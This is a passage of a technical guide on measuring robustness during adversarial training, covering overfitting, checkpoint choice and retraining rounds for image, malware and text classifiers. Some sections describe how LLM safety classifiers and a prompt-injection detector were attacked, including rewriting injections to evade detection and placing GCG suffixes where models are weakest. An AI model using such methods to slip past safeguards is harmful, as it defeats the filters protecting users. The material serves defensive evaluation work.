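Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the production system's 0.050% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 2025 version's 0.38%. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the 0.38% is an increase over an unguarded model in a sample and the 0.050% is the share of a month's traffic that the system flagged. Compared with Cunningham and colleagues' own copy of the previous design, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Some of the refused requests may have been harmful, so the false-alarm rate could be lower than the refusal rate.

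The two-filter system dominates both the previous design and the single filter on vulnerabilities and refusals. The production system had fewer vulnerabilities per attempt than the two-filter system but would refuse 500 requests in a million instead of 360, so neither dominates the other. The difference in vulnerabilities is very uncertain, because testers found one in 198,000 attempts on the production system and would have found between one and two at the two-filter system's rate. The production system's clearest advantage is that it uses about an eighth as much computation.

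## Tracking the numbers within one training run

Clean accuracy usually rises slowly until the end of an adversarial training run, but robust accuracy often falls before then. It can peak around the middle and then decline for many epochs (passes through the training data), or collapse within a fraction of an epoch. Researchers call the slow decline robust overfitting and the sudden collapse catastrophic overfitting. In both cases, the evaluator's result depends on which checkpoint they test.

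### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues described the slow decline in 2020. They trained a CIFAR-10 network for 200 epochs against PGD-10 at 8/255, and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, to a tenth after epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, robust error on the test images reached its lowest point, 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end, although robust error on the training images was still falling. Converted to accuracies, the results are:

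| Checkpoint | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-10) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 86.1% | 56.8% | 34.0% |
| Average of the last five epochs | 86.6% | 48.6% | 43.9% |

Clean accuracy rose by half a point while robust accuracy fell by 8.2 points, so anyone watching only clean accuracy would have kept the less robust classifier. The "± 0.41" on the final robust error is the standard deviation over the last five epochs of a run. It shows that the curve had settled, but not how much the result would change with another training seed.

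Clean accuracy sometimes falls as training continues. When Rice and colleagues continued training a public robust model for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, robust error rose from a best of 62.7% to 85.5%, and clean error rose from 37.0% to 50.5%. Both error curves were very noisy, with standard deviations of about 9 and 14 points over the last five epochs.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping an earlier checkpoint. It also changed how researchers saw several years of apparent progress. For example, most of the apparent gain of TRADES over the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues came from the choice of checkpoint. The published robust error of TRADES, 43.4%, came from a checkpoint near its peak, and when Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, the error rose to 50.6%. Plain PGD training, stopped at its own peak and tested with the same network design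 and attack, had an error of 42.3%.

Rice and colleagues also tried penalizing large weights, cutting patches out of the training images, and blending pairs of images. Used alone, none of these methods beat early stopping. Larger networks reached higher robust accuracy but still lost much of it by the end of training.

### Explanations and newer remedies

Hameed and Buesser (2022) point out in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* that there were by then conflicting explanations for the decline in robust accuracy during training. In one, the cause was training examples with a high loss, which the network can only memorize. In another, it was examples with a low loss, which the network fits too closely. Remedies based on either idea reduced the decline, but combining them brought little further gain in robust accuracy.

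More recent work mostly supports the first explanation. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained 60 ResNet-18 networks, using six methods with ten seeds each. At their most robust checkpoints, all 60 got the same 5,217 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images wrong. For a much larger design the number was 1,559, so most of these images can be classified robustly, but not by the smaller network.

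Lee and Chung then replaced up to 20% of the learnable images in their training sets with these unlearnable ones. The more they replaced, the worse the overfitting became. They also proved, for a simplified two-layer network, that a few unlearnable examples are enough to cause overfitting. The network first learns the useful signal, after which only the unlearnable examples still have a large loss. It lowers that loss by memorizing their random noise, which gives an attacker a new way to change its answers on test data. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) likewise finds that models in adversarial training learn hard examples mainly by memorizing them, and that these examples become harder to learn as the permitted perturbation grows.

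Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, looked instead at which features the network stops using. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so wheels help to tell either from a frog. But wheels also raise the "truck" score on a picture of a car, and training penalizes that if the label is 100% "car". The network therefore relies less on shared features late in training. An index of how much the classes share features fell from 25.6 at the best checkpoint to 9.0 at the last, as robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. This is a correlation, so Lee and Chung's swapping of images is stronger evidence of a cause. A network could both drop shared features and memorize noise, so the two accounts are compatible.

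Both accounts are reasons to use softer labels, such as 70% "car" and 20% "truck". In distillation, a trained network, the teacher, supplies these labels to a new one, the student. Lee and Chung compared a teacher that gave the unlearnable images low-confidence labels with one that gave them high-confidence labels. Averaged over five distillation methods, robust accuracy fell 0.53 points between its peak and the end of training for students of the low-confidence teacher, and 7.23 points for students of the high-confidence teacher. Final clean accuracy was similar, at 85.1% and 84.3% respectively.

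Averaging the weights during training is another common remedy. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) report 85.35% clean accuracy and 44.33% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 with ordinary PGD training. With weight averaging, clean accuracy was 82.36% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.49%, so the attack success rate fell from 48.1% to 38.7%. A better optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, does not seem to be enough to prevent overfitting. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that models trained with Muon gained robustness much faster early in training, but several runs still overfitted late in training.

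### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting mostly affects training on FGSM, the single-step attack, which developers use because it is fast. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained a CIFAR-10 network this way in about 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD training with the same speed-ups. They also gave the collapse its name. These are some of their FGSM results at 8/255, tested with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts:

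| Starting point and step size in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original image, 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Original image, 8/255, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random, 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random, 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random, 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The classifier with the highest clean accuracy here has no robustness. Early stopping helps much less than it does against robust overfitting, because robustness can collapse before the network has finished learning.

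Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse almost batch by batch. With one measurement per epoch, robust accuracy under PGD-10 simply drops from 45% to 0.5% between two readings. Pan retrained the network, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and saved its weights every 100 batches, or about four times per epoch. Two consecutive checkpoints then looked like this:

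| | Last healthy checkpoint | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Robust accuracy (PGD-10) | 44% | 11% |
| Attack success rate | about 40% | about 86% |

Finer measurements showed that most of the fall happened within 75 batches. Images whose correct class had only a small lead over the next class tended to fail first, and 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median one.

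The training attack had stopped working. Pan measured the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The cosine fell from 0.82 to 0.00 between the two checkpoints. From then on, the network was in effect training on clean images, which explains why clean accuracy rose.

In smoothed curves from three runs, the cosine started to fall 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy did, and Pan regards this as the only warning. Smoothing may have made this short warning look longer than it was, given that the cosine was still 0.82 at the last healthy checkpoint in the table.

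A weak test attack would have missed the collapse. Measured accuracy under PGD-3, with steps of 2/255, rose to 86%, which would have put the attack success rate at 14% or less. Pan attributes the high accuracy to gradient masking. The three steps also can't move a pixel more than 6/255 from its value at the start of the attack.

### Why the training loss did not reveal it

The training loss measures errors under the training attack, and the network was still resisting that attack. To see how little the loss registered, Pan took the averaged weights w̄, which were still robust, and the current weights *w*, and tested points on the line between them:

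$$w(\alpha)=\bar w+\alpha\,(w-\bar w)$$

Pan interpolated between the averaged weights (α = 0) and the current ones (α = 1), recomputing the training attack at each point. On the paths to collapsed weights, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level and was no lower at the collapsed end. Training follows the slope of the loss, and these paths had almost no slope, so training did little to move the weights back.

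The loss gave no usable warning, but the 7.5% band is wider than it sounds if the loss included the label smoothing that Pan used in training. With a smoothing factor of 0.4 and ten classes, the target is 64% for the right class and 4% for each of the others. A perfect match to these targets has a loss of 1.44, and uniform guessing has a loss of 2.30. The band around a loss of 1.8 would then cover nearly a third of that range.

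Wong and colleagues suggest that the single-step attack fails because it lacks variety. Without a random start, FGSM never changes a pixel by an amount between 0 and ε, so the network may learn to resist only full-sized changes. When they attacked collapsed networks with PGD, more of the successful changes were intermediate in size.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, point to gradients concentrated in a few pixels. FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount, so most of the change then goes to pixels where the gradient is tiny. They estimate how many input values matter by

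$$\mathrm{PR}_1=\left(\frac{\lVert g\rVert_1}{\lVert g\rVert_2}\right)^2$$

where *g* is the gradient, ‖*g*‖₁ the sum of its absolute values and ‖*g*‖₂ its length. If *k* values are equally large and the rest are zero, PR₁ is *k*. Their remedy adjusts the shape of the permitted set to this number, making it closer to an ℓ2 bound when the gradient is concentrated. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the FGSM pattern to a backdoor trigger that the network learns to recognize.

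*SORA* (2026) groups existing remedies into families, including ones that add randomness to the attack and ones that adapt its step size. Their training times differ a lot. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a method that adds extra noise before the FGSM step reached 47.8% accuracy under AutoAttack after 1,941 seconds of training, while one that penalizes changes in gradient direction near the image took 5,612 seconds to reach 48.0%.

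### Resetting to averaged weights

Pan's remedy uses the running average of the weights that many training programs already keep. After every batch, the program updates it by

$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w+0.0005\,w$$

After 100 batches, only about 5% of the averaged weights comes from the new weights, so the average changes little during a sudden collapse. In the run above, the averaged network's robust accuracy stayed between 44% and 46% throughout. Pan's guard measures robust accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 validation images after each epoch. If robust accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the guard replaces the current weights with the average and training continues. Resets are at least three epochs apart, and there are at most five.

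The 8-point threshold comes from observed runs. Over 600 healthy epochs, robust accuracy was never more than 6.5 points below its best, and in the first bad epoch of every collapse it was at least 9.6 points below. One run finished at 50.61% under AutoAttack with a threshold of 8 points, but at 7.94% with a threshold of 10, because the reset came an epoch later, when the average was already contaminated. Robust accuracy may fluctuate differently with another network or dataset, so a developer should check the size of healthy dips before using the same threshold.

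The guard also does not fix plain FGSM training, the method in which Pan studied the collapse. The average eventually drifts in that method too, and the guarded run reached only 38.34%. The successful runs used a training loss that also penalizes differences between the network's scores on clean and attacked images. With that loss and the guard, the network averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack, about the same as PGD training with weight averaging, in roughly half the time. None of the four guarded runs collapsed, but four runs are too few to rule out a high failure rate.

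### What to log

An evaluator can tell the two kinds of overfitting apart by running a multi-step attack on both training and validation images:

| Measurement | Robust overfitting | Catastrophic overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Usually rises slightly | Often rises, sometimes quickly |
| Multi-step attack, validation images | Accuracy declines over many epochs | Accuracy collapses, often within one epoch |
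| Multi-step attack, training images | Accuracy keeps rising | Accuracy collapses |
| Single-step training attack | Not applicable to PGD training | Accuracy stays high or rises |

Wong and colleagues detect catastrophic overfitting by running five steps of PGD on a single training batch after each epoch. Robust overfitting doesn't show up on training images, so the evaluator needs validation images to detect it.

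A reasonable procedure for the whole run is:

1. Before training, set aside some of the training data for validation. Pan and Yao use 1,000 images for CIFAR-10.
2. At every checkpoint, record clean accuracy and robust accuracy on the validation set, using a multi-step attack such as PGD-10 with the same random starting points each time.
3. Choose the checkpoint with the highest validation robust accuracy.
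4. Test that checkpoint once on the test set with a stronger attack, such as AutoAttack. Test the last checkpoint in the same way.
5. Report clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate for both, with their epoch numbers.

PGD-10 on 1,000 images takes about 10,000 gradient computations. An epoch of FGSM training on 49,000 images takes about 98,000, so the check adds roughly 10%. With the same amount of computation, the evaluator could instead test 250 images every 100 batches. That sample is large enough to detect a fall of 33 points, and the more frequent tests show more precisely when the fall began. An averaged checkpoint also needs its batch-normalization statistics recomputed on training images before it is tested. In Pan's measurements, averaged networks scored no better than chance without this step.

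The choice in step 3 should use robust accuracy, because the other two numbers can pick a bad checkpoint. Suppose the log of a run includes these three:

| Epoch | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 33% | 26.7% |
| 105 | 82% | 53% | 35.4% |
| 200 | 85% | 46% | 45.9% |

The best checkpoint by clean accuracy is epoch 200, after robust overfitting has set in. The best by attack success rate is epoch 5, when the classifier still misclassifies more than half of the clean images. A developer who needs a minimum clean accuracy can set it before training and choose the most robust checkpoint that meets it. If the classifier must withstand several kinds of perturbation, such as ℓ∞ and ℓ2, *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* recommends choosing the checkpoint by the share of validation images it classifies correctly under all of them.

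Hameed and Buesser's results show why a report should include both the best and last checkpoints. Standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reached 82.03% clean accuracy and 48.04% accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint, and 84.37% and 42.64% at the last. With weight perturbation, the remedy aimed at low-loss examples, AutoAttack accuracy was 50.43% at the best checkpoint and 49.96% at the last. The remedy's gain was 2.4 percentage points between the best checkpoints but 7.3 between the last ones. A reader who saw only the last checkpoints would mistake reduced overfitting for a large gain in peak robustness.

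### The bias from choosing on the test set

Hameed and Buesser chose their best checkpoints by accuracy on the test set, as did Rice and colleagues in most of their comparisons. This inflates the result, because the highest of many measurements is usually high partly by luck. If 50 checkpoints were equally robust and each measurement had an independent random error of 0.5 points, the best would appear about 1.1 points too high on average. Checkpoints from one run are similar networks tested on the same images, so they share most of their measurement errors and the bias is usually smaller.

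In one case, Rice and colleagues measured the bias from choosing a checkpoint on the test set. Choosing by 1,000 validation images gave a test robust error of 46.9%, while choosing by the test set gave 46.7%. A bias of 0.2 points is small next to an 8-point decline, but it could decide a comparison between two methods a few tenths of a point apart. It also favors whichever method had more checkpoints or settings to choose from.

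The gap between the best and last checkpoints can also come from swings in robust error between epochs rather than overfitting. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by another classifier, robust error was 40.2% at the best checkpoint and averaged 47.1% over the last five epochs, with a standard deviation of 4.32 points. They attribute the gap mainly to these swings. With 10,000 test images, random sampling error is only about 0.5 points, so the checkpoints really did differ, and a validation set could help find a good one.

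### When validation accuracy stays high

Measurements on validation data can miss a failure. In one of Pan's runs without the guard, robust accuracy on the validation set was still 59.2% under PGD-10 at the end of training. On the test set, it was 25.6% under PGD-50 and 7.6% under AutoAttack, while clean accuracy had risen to 92.6%. The cosine between the training attack and PGD also seemed fine, at 0.85. Pan concludes that the network had memorized the validation distribution and that no measurement on validation data could have revealed the problem.

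The published figures do not establish this, because the validation and test results differ in both the images and the number of attack steps. The validation result comes from ten steps and the test result from fifty, and there is no PGD-10 result on the test set for that run. The validation images may have been unrepresentative, or ten steps may have been too few. Running PGD-50 or AutoAttack on the validation images would have distinguished between these explanations. The run's clean accuracy was also suspicious, because it fell outside the 79% to 81% range of the healthy runs of the same method.

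An evaluator can therefore run the stronger attack on the chosen checkpoint with the validation images before using the test set. If robust accuracy drops sharply, they can choose another checkpoint without having used any test data. If it drops sharply only on the test set, they should report that result and look for the cause, such as validation images that had leaked into training. Choosing another checkpoint because it does better on the test set would bring back the selection bias, and a fair estimate would then need new test data.

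## Tracking the numbers over rounds of retraining

A developer who retrains in rounds usually plots each new classifier's attack success rate against the round number. The rate tends to fall, which may be because the classifier has become harder to attack, or only because it has learned to handle the particular attacked examples in its training data. Clean accuracy can also drift over the rounds, which changes what the success rate means.

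### Five to sixty rounds on text classifiers

Howe and colleagues added 200 newly attacked examples to their training pool in each round. Over the rounds, they raised the number of iterations of GCG, the training attack, from 8 towards 64. They then tested the saved classifiers on 500 clean and 500 attacked validation examples. Each test used the same number of GCG iterations for every round, either 64 or 128.

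On several tasks, attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size. Clean accuracy usually held steady or improved, so the fall can't be explained by a drop in the number of inputs classified correctly before the attack, which is the denominator of attack success rate. At these success rates, a spam filter with 98% clean accuracy would have a robust accuracy below 10% at the start, above 78% after five rounds, and above 93% once attack success rate was below 5%.

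The round number is a poor unit for comparing models of different sizes. In round *r* of *R*, the training attack ran for 8 + 56*r*/*R* iterations. The largest model had five rounds, so the attack ran for 64 iterations in its fifth. The smallest had 60 rounds, so the attack ran for about 13 iterations in its fifth. Larger models also needed fewer rounds than smaller ones to reach the same robustness, but more compute, so they look easier to harden when robustness is plotted against rounds and harder when it is plotted against compute.

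A low attack success rate also holds only for the attacker's current compute budget. At every model size, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much compute to keep the success rate at 2%. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew.

### Attacks outside the training data

Howe and colleagues also found that robustness to GCG carried over to BEAST, a weaker attack that the classifiers had not trained on. BEAST builds a suffix token by token and keeps the seven most promising versions at each step. The gains against BEAST were roughly proportional to those against GCG, regardless of model size.

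Changing the position of the attack made more difference. When GCG inserted its tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large spam filters kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When GCG inserted them at the start, no model size was reliably robust. Howe and colleagues ran the last test with only one seed because it takes more computation, since the model has to reprocess everything after an early change. Even so, the failure at every size is a strong warning for anyone whose attackers can choose where to insert text.

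How well robustness transfers also depends on the attack used in training. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) retrained seven kinds of Android malware detector for 15 rounds each, with ten seeds. Both of their attacks add pieces of harmless code to a malicious app. APG greedily picks the pieces that contribute most to a harmless verdict, while REPLICANT learns by trial and error which sequences of pieces work. The table gives the average attack success rates after the last round, on malware that every detector caught before the attack.

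| Attack used in retraining | Tested with REPLICANT | Tested with APG |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

One result was more extreme than the averages. After retraining on APG, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) let through 7.8% of malware altered by APG but 77.4% of malware altered by REPLICANT. An evaluator who tested it only against APG would have approved it. McFadden and colleagues think REPLICANT transfers better because it produces more varied examples while it is still learning, whereas APG reuses a small set of changes.

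Image classifiers can show the same asymmetry. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) introduces an attack called RLAB and compares it with SimBA, an existing one. A model retrained on RLAB had an error rate of 7.8% under SimBA, but one retrained on SimBA had a rate of 88.6% under RLAB.

*Antares-Smaug* (2026) suggests that transfer can depend on the surface form of an attack. Its text attacks insert a sentence that names one of the possible answers. Retraining on one family of such sentences protected the model almost as well against the other families. But retraining on any one of them never changed the success rate of a different kind of attack, the "description family", by more than 0.6 points. A second attack that closely resembles the training attack is therefore a poor test of transfer.

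### Replayed examples and fresh attacks

Suppose an evaluator attacks the same 1,000 test examples after every round and keeps the altered copies. The classifier gets the same 900 unaltered examples right each time, so clean accuracy stays at 90%. Each cell in the table shows the share of those 900 that a classifier gets wrong after they are altered. All the numbers are invented.

| Classifier | Copies made against round 0 | Against round 1 | Against round 2 | Against round 3 |
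|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 (before retraining) | 90% | 74% | 66% | 61% |
| Round 1 | 12% | 78% | 67% | 62% |
| Round 2 | 5% | 14% | 70% | 63% |
| Round 3 | 3% | 6% | 13% | 65% |

An evaluator who makes the altered copies once, against the original classifier, and reuses them after every round sees only the first column, where attack success rate falls from 90% to 3% and robust accuracy seems to reach 87.3%. The diagonal gives the results of attacking each classifier afresh. There, attack success rate falls only to 65% and robust accuracy ends at 31.5%, so retraining helped, but much less than the first column suggests.

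Old copies are still useful because an example counts as broken if any permitted alteration fools the classifier, so the evaluator can combine the results in the bottom row. The combined success rate is 65% if the old copies break only examples that the fresh attack also breaks, and 87% if there is no overlap. The cells above the diagonal show whether a weakness is new. Copies made against round 3 fool the original classifier 61% of the time, so most of the remaining weaknesses were there before retraining began.

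Real detectors can show an even wider gap. In *Mal-D2GAN* (2025), a random-forest malware detector caught all the old adversarial samples after five retrainings. Once the attacker had retrained its generator against the updated detector, the detector caught only 0.29% of the new samples. After the same procedure with two older generators, the detector caught 17% of the new samples from one and all of those from the other. An evaluator who had used only the last generator would have found no problem, because even a fresh attack can be weak.

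A fixed set of attacks can make a detector look more robust than it is, even if the detector is never retrained. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested Prompt-Guard-2, a released detector of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a language model will read. The detector missed 59.3% of a fixed set of attacks, and 98.9% after a simple program rewrote the same attacks to get past it.

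Changing the attack's strength between rounds also distorts the curve. Suppose that over ten rounds the success rate of an 8-iteration attack falls from 60% to 10%, and that of a 64-iteration attack falls from 90% to 40%, a drop of 50 points for each. If the evaluator plots the success rate of the training attack, which grows from 8 to 64 iterations over those rounds, the curve falls only from 60% to 40%, a drop of 20 points. Weakening the attack over time, perhaps to save compute, would exaggerate the progress.

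Keeping the attack strength constant does not help if the attack is too weak. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared two search budgets for attacks on a document retrieval model. The drop in attack success after adversarial training looked much larger with the smaller budget. Howe and colleagues' 128-iteration test is a reasonable safeguard because it uses twice as many iterations as the strongest attack in their training.

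### An early case with human attackers

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a project at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research that trained a classifier to block any story continuation in which a character was injured. In the first of three rounds of attacks, contractors wrote adversarial examples by hand. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased them. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on everything collected so far, dropping some ordinary examples to keep the total at 166,210.

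People don't make a fixed number of attempts per example, so Ziegler and colleagues measured how long each successful attack took. With the tool, the average rose from 13 minutes against the first classifier to 26 minutes against the last. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44, a factor of 2.2 (95% interval 1.5 to 3.5).

Performance on ordinary text did not get worse with retraining. Among 100,033 new story excerpts, 2,447 contained an injury, and each of the four classifiers missed two or three of those. They blocked between 24.5% and 27.8% of the harmless excerpts, and the last classifier blocked the fewest. Clean accuracy was therefore only about 73% to 76%. The team had deliberately set very cautious thresholds after finding that these hardly affected the quality of the stories that got through.

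Ziegler and colleagues also built a real version of the grid above, testing each classifier on the attacks aimed at each of the others. The last classifier resisted most attacks aimed at its predecessors. Attacks aimed at the last classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so they shared most of its remaining weaknesses. The tool accepted only successful attacks, so every classifier failed on 100% of the attacks aimed at it, which makes the grid's diagonal uninformative. Only the time attacks took shows that new ones had become harder to find.

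Those times reflect how the contractors worked more than how attackers in general would. Against the later classifiers, the contractors tended to submit borderline cases, such as a death that the text only implied. The researchers used the same tool with different strategies and could still produce examples with direct injuries.

### When the gains reverse

Robustness from one round can disappear in the next. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, studied a defender who learns about new kinds of attack one at a time. They trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ2-bounded changes, then retrained it for ten epochs on each of three further attacks. These were StAdv, which distorts the image's geometry, then ℓ∞-bounded changes, then Recolor, which shifts the colours. In one version, each retraining used only the newest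 attack:

| Newest attack in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under StAdv | StAdv success rate | Worst of attacks known so far | Worst of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 91.17% | 2.08% | 97.7% | 69.70% | 1.24% |
| StAdv | 80.89% | 54.50% | 32.6% | 41.05% | 5.87% |
| ℓ∞ | 87.99% | 11.17% | 87.3% | 7.95% | 7.74% |
| Recolor | 90.41% | 3.93% | 95.7% | 2.49% | 2.49% |

In the last two columns, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in the set. The network gained robustness to StAdv when it trained on that attack, then lost nearly all of it over the next two rounds. Clean accuracy dropped by ten points and then recovered almost completely, so a developer watching only it would have thought the later rounds were repairing the damage.

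The set of known attacks grew every round, so the drop from 69.7% to 2.5% in the known-attacks column compares results on different sets of attacks. Against all four attacks, the network never scored above 8%.

Continuing to train on old attacks prevents much of the loss in accuracy. Dai and colleagues kept training on every known attack, using those that still caused many errors more often. Accuracy under StAdv was 54.3% after the second stage and 44.8% after the fourth. Accuracy under the worst of the four attacks ended at 29.4%, and clean accuracy at 86.6%.

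Ordinary updates can undo robustness too. McFadden and colleagues took detectors that had completed their 15 adversarial rounds and updated them monthly on new apps. Without the updates, a fixed attack succeeded 0.1% of the time on average over three years, but the detectors classified new apps poorly. With ordinary updates, they classified new apps much better, but the same attack succeeded 19.4% of the time. Adding freshly attacked malware to each update kept the attack's success rate at 0.6% and preserved nearly all of the improvement on new apps. A fresh attacker would probably have succeeded more often than the fixed one in all three cases.

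Success rates also climb when attackers gain new options. In another test, McFadden and colleagues retrained detectors with only half of the available code pieces. REPLICANT evaded these detectors 8.7% of the time when it used the same half, and 91.3% of the time when it could use the full set. The detectors were the same in both cases, so an evaluator who extends the attack should rerun it on the earlier rounds before concluding that the newest classifier is worse.

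In other studies, the defender does better. In *NetGuise* (2026), the attackers are programs that disguise network traffic to get past a classifier that blocks it. They retrained after every update to the classifier, but their success rates fell in every round. The paper attributes this to the defender seeing the attacker's latest output each time. But the classifier trained only on the most recent disguises, so the falling rates do not show whether earlier disguises would have worked again.

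*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) found that 90% of attacks on one malware family still succeeded after a single retraining. Repeated rounds restored nearly complete detection and raised clean accuracy to 100%. That result covers one family, and whether a detector keeps its gains probably depends on how many different attacks it must withstand at once.

### What moves clean accuracy

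Clean accuracy changes between rounds for several reasons, and each leaves a different trace in the three numbers. In this invented example, the classifier starts with 90% clean and 60% robust accuracy:

| What happened in the next round | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 60% | 33.3% |
| It forgot some ordinary inputs | 80% | 55% | 31.3% |
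| It forgot an earlier attack | 91% | 45% | 50.5% |
| It trained on a larger share of attacked examples | 87% | 66% | 24.1% |
| It trained on attacked examples with wrong labels | 86% | 65% | 24.4% |

Forgetting happens when new training overwrites what a classifier had learned. If it forgets ordinary inputs, clean and robust accuracy both fall, but attack success rate may improve (fall) slightly because there are fewer correct answers left to attack. If it forgets an earlier attack, clean accuracy may rise, as in Dai and colleagues' last two rounds, and the evaluator can detect the loss only by running that attack again.

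Training on a larger share of attacked examples usually raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. Howe and colleagues used 80% attacked examples from the fourth round on and still saw no general loss of clean accuracy, perhaps because most of their tasks were easy for the models. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) got its best results on a text model by training on attacked examples alone, with over 83% accuracy on the original data and over 48% under attack. Finding the right mix therefore requires trials on the task at hand.

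Attacked examples can also change the balance between classes. About 10% of Ziegler and colleagues' initial training excerpts contained an injury, compared with 62% of the training examples from the rewriting tool. Malware attackers alter only malware, so all their examples belong to one class. A classifier trained on many of these may start to label everything malicious.

This could partly explain why McFadden and colleagues' detectors got worse on ordinary apps. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month of testing. One detector's score fell from 78.7 to 60.8, while another's did not fall. Reporting the false-alarm and miss rates separately would show whether the class balance caused the drop.

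Wrong labels are harder to spot. Suppose an attack turns a positive film review into a negative one, and the trainer keeps the label "positive". The classifier then learns to call some negative reviews positive, which lowers clean accuracy. If the evaluator's attack makes the same kind of change and keeps the old label, the evaluation counts the wrong answer as correct, and robust accuracy seems to rise. The last two rows of the table are therefore almost identical, although only the first describes a real gain in robustness. Relabelling a sample of the attacked examples by hand would distinguish the two cases.

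Ziegler and colleagues had people label all their adversarial examples. In training, they counted "unsure" answers as injuries, which made the classifier more cautious but could also have taught it to block harmless text.

Clean accuracy may also change because the classifier has had more training. *Antares-Smaug* controls for this by giving a second model the same number of extra examples, all unaltered copies of existing ones. Training on all four families of attack changed clean accuracy by −1.9 points relative to that control, with a 95% interval from −4.6 to +0.5. The attacked examples may have lowered clean accuracy, but the data are also compatible with no reduction.

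### A protocol for every round

The developer should settle the following before the first round:

1. Separate the examples used for training attacks, for validation and for the final test. *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, for instance, builds its attacks on one set of harmful behaviours and measures success on another.
2. Choose one strong main attack, at least as strong as any used in training, and keep its settings the same throughout. After every round, run it afresh against the new classifier on the same validation examples.
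3. Choose a second attack that works differently and never train on it. Run it in every round too, but don't use its results to choose between classifiers. If it later becomes part of the training, replace it with another.
4. Replay the altered examples from earlier rounds and report the result separately, to detect forgetting.
5. Record clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate for each attack, and save every classifier so that later attacks can go back to it.
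6. Write down the stopping rule and the lowest acceptable clean accuracy.

Results for fixed and fresh attacks belong side by side, as in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026), which lists static and adaptive success rates for each adversarially trained classifier. It also helps to run the fresh attack before and after each retraining. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026) did this for an image classifier over 12 monthly rounds. Fresh attacks cut the classifier's accuracy on the attacked images, in some months nearly to zero, and retraining restored it.

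These tests can take more compute than the training attacks. With Howe and colleagues' settings, the training attacks take up to 12,800 example-iterations per round (200 examples for up to 64 iterations each), while the validation attacks take up to 64,000 (500 examples for 128 iterations each). A developer without enough compute for this should test fewer examples or skip some rounds, on a schedule fixed in advance, instead of cutting the number of iterations.

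The stopping rule should depend on the main attack, not on how many new examples the training attack finds. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* stopped retraining one model when none of 227,944 attack attempts on the training behaviours succeeded. Stopping was sensible because there was nothing left to add to the pool, but a stronger search might have found more examples. McFadden and colleagues' supply of new attacked examples collapsed after five rounds when they kept the attacker's training budget fixed, but lasted for all 15 when they doubled the budget every five rounds.

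Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, train detectors of covert propaganda accounts against simulated accounts that learn to evade them. They stop once both sides' average rewards and the detector's miss rate on validation data are stable over two consecutive windows of several rounds. Windows make sense because single rounds are noisy. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, accuracy under attack rose overall during 100 rounds but swung widely from one round to the next.

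A developer could stop retraining when robust accuracy under the main attack has improved by less than two points over three rounds, when clean accuracy has been below the agreed minimum for two rounds in a row, or after 15 rounds. The developer then keeps the classifier with the highest validation robust accuracy among those that meet the clean accuracy minimum, and runs the final test on it once.

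## Finding out how much the numbers differ between seeds

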